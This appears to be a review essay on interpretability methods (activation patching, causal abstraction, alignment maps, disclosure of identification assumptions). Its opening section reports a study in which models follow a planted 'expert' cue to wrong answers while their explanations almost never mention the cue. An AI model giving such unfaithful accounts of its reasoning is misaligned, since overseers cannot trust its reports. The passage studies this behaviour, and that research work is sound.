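The experiment gives a model a multiple-choice question with an added sentence saying that a domain expert chose a particular option. That option is always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, the three main models chose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue than without it. When asked why they chose it, two of these models mentioned the cue in under 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%. The computation behind an explanation may still have used the cue even if the explanation didn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internal computation.

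Eftekharizadeh defines causal access in terms of replacing the cue's representation at some place in the network with that of a cue naming a different option. The explanation has causal access to the cue at that place if the replacement moves the explanation towards what the other cue would have produced, and does so by more than a matched intervention that carries no information about which option the cue named.

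One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. Activations from a run with the original cue moved the measured output by 0.194, and those from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue named, so the 0.194 alone does not show that information about the cue reached the explanation. In a version that compared the cues with neutral text of the same length, the difference between them was −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

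In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the residual stream that encode which option the cue names. On held-out questions, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the differences that changing the cue made to the stream. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the part of the stream along the relevant direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. The effect of each intervention was measured by the shift in the model's next-token probabilities just before the explanation began, as a share of the shift from changing the cue in the prompt itself.

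There were two controls. One was a random direction with the same statistical profile as the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, but with scrambled labels for the options that the cues named. To pass, an intervention needed a reliable effect. The control had to reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of a 95% interval, and the control's own effect had to be small.

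| Model | Rise in cued answers (points) | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 0.00% | −0.02% | no reliable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 0.00% | 0.01% | reliable for replacing, but negligible; fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.28% | 0.00% | scrambled control reproduces 61–76% of the erasing effect; fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | −0.06% | 0.05% | passes for replacing |

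Results from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model show why the choice of control matters. Erasing the cue direction had a reliably larger effect than erasing the random direction, so a study with only that control would have reported a success. But erasing the scrambled direction, an edit of similar size, reproduced most of the effect. The smallest model's pass is doubtful because the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the one along the random direction. This difference in size could itself explain the larger effect.

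This test is stronger than the usual patching score because it compares two interventions with each other, rather than one intervention with an undisturbed run. Any effect the two interventions share cancels out, provided the interventions are equally large. In the example with h and k, one intervention could insert the value of h from another Mary prompt, and the other the value from a John prompt. The two outputs then differ by 2 if h carries the answer, but are the same if h only scales, even though patching from the reference prompt has an effect of −1 in both networks.

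Passing the test still doesn't identify a head's whole role, because a head that works out the answer and a head that copies it from an earlier head would both pass. Also, in this experiment, changing the cue changes both which option the expert favours and whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion.

Eftekharizadeh reads a failure only as "not established". This caution is justified because the edits changed the stream at a single position and left the words of the cue in the prompt, where later attention heads could still read them. An explanation that relied on the cue through those heads would barely respond to the edit. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the explanations used the cue, though they are good evidence that high decodability and a reliable patching effect do not establish use.

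### Swapping values in an algorithm and a network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a complete hypothesis about how a network does a task. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple algorithm with named variables, aligns each variable with a part of the network, and makes the same interchange intervention in the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the outputs should agree.

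Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes. The right output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second does (Y₂), and then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂. A swap of Y₁ could go like this:

| Run | Shapes | Y₁ | Y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | square, square, triangle, pentagon | true | false | false |
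| Other input | square, triangle, pentagon, pentagon | false | true | false |
| Base input with Y₁ from the other | | false | false | true |

Both inputs give "false", but the algorithm predicts that the swap gives "true", so a network can't match the prediction just by copying the other input's output. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons correspond to Y₁ and another four to Y₂. Its output matched the algorithm's on every swap, including the 531,441 combinations of three inputs that replace both variables. For trained networks, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

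The small network with a backup shows what this adds to an ordinary patching result. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network copies x into a variable A and outputs A, and we align A with component a. The algorithm and the network give the same outputs on the inputs 0 and 1. If we put the value of a from x = 1 into the run with x = 0, both give 1. If we put the value from x = 0 into the run with x = 1, the algorithm gives 0 but the network gives 0.7. They therefore agree on three of the four swaps, counting the two in which an input supplies its own value. Patching alone would give an effect of −0.3, which we couldn't judge right or wrong without a prediction. The algorithm predicts an effect of −1, so the result is evidence against it and suggests that it leaves something out.

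High accuracy is therefore stronger evidence for a claim about a role than a nonzero patching effect. It does not show how the network computed the variable, since the score compares only the outputs after a swap. Accuracy also depends on the alignment. A variable in a trained network rarely corresponds to a neat set of neurons, so researchers usually train a map that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates and translate the result back. Because they train the map to make the network agree with the algorithm, some of the agreement may come from the map.

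Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if there are no limits on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input and that each layer can be set to produce any desired output. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and set the activations so that the network gives the required output.

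The problem also appears in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the name task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. On the shapes task, such maps exceeded 80% with an untrained network. Linear maps, which only rotate the activation space, came close to perfect accuracy on the name task only when the 410-million-parameter model had finished training. But the flexible maps stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs in the shapes task, apparently because they were not powerful enough.

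The general proof does not apply if the map is restricted to rotations, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues do not want to build this assumption into the framework, since some networks seem to violate it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. A sensible control, much like Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels, is to fit a map to an untrained network in the same way. If that map fits equally well, the fit is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

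Even intervening on a linear direction can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has the value x but connects to nothing, while the second is always 0 but feeds the output directly. The direction halfway between them tracks x. If we replace the value along this direction at x = 1 with its value at x = 0, the neurons move from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the output falls by 0.5. The intervention activates a connection that plays no part in normal operation. Replacing the whole layer's values would reveal this, because the second neuron is 0 for both inputs and so the output would not change.

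Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there need not be a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules for different purposes, and researchers should likewise judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is reasonable for levels of description, but it does not justify every alignment. The maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models predicted the results of interventions on held-out prompts, so predictive success is not enough to make an alignment acceptable.

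### Should authors disclose their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers address such gaps explicitly in their papers. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For activation patching, their examples include the assumptions that the circuit contains all relevant pathways and that patching does not activate dormant ones. They want abstracts to state whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy used to support it. They want the main text to list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

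Lin and Liu examined ten papers, chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a classifier to read information from activations). None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. In a second survey of 30 papers, two coders also found no section on identification assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of these papers treated validation as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

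The second survey adds little because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have seen a section of the main text. They also agreed in only 57% of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, which is not much better than chance on the usual measure (a kappa of 0.26). The first survey used the main texts, but only one person coded the ten papers, and some verdicts look harsh. For example, Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for the GPT-2 circuit of Wang and colleagues, who did test whether their circuit was complete and reported large failures.

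A deeper objection is to the comparison with economics, from which Lin and Liu take their model. Economists need assumptions to infer an effect from the available data, but researchers can rerun a network with one thing changed. The claim that replacing a by 0 changes y by −0.3 on a given input needs no identification assumption, because the experiment measures that change directly.

Many of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list can also be tested directly. Researchers can freeze a suspected parallel pathway, or remove more components together if they suspect one is missing. Running these experiments is better than declaring an assumption about their outcome. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections may become boilerplate.

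Their demand is stronger for claims that go beyond the measured effect. A researcher with full access to a network must still decide which prompts the claim should cover, which replacement values are fair and which rival roles are worth testing. More swaps cannot justify the choice of alignment map, since a flexible enough map can pass them whatever the algorithm. Researchers who claim that a component computes a particular variable should therefore state which maps they allowed and how well the same procedure fits an untrained network.
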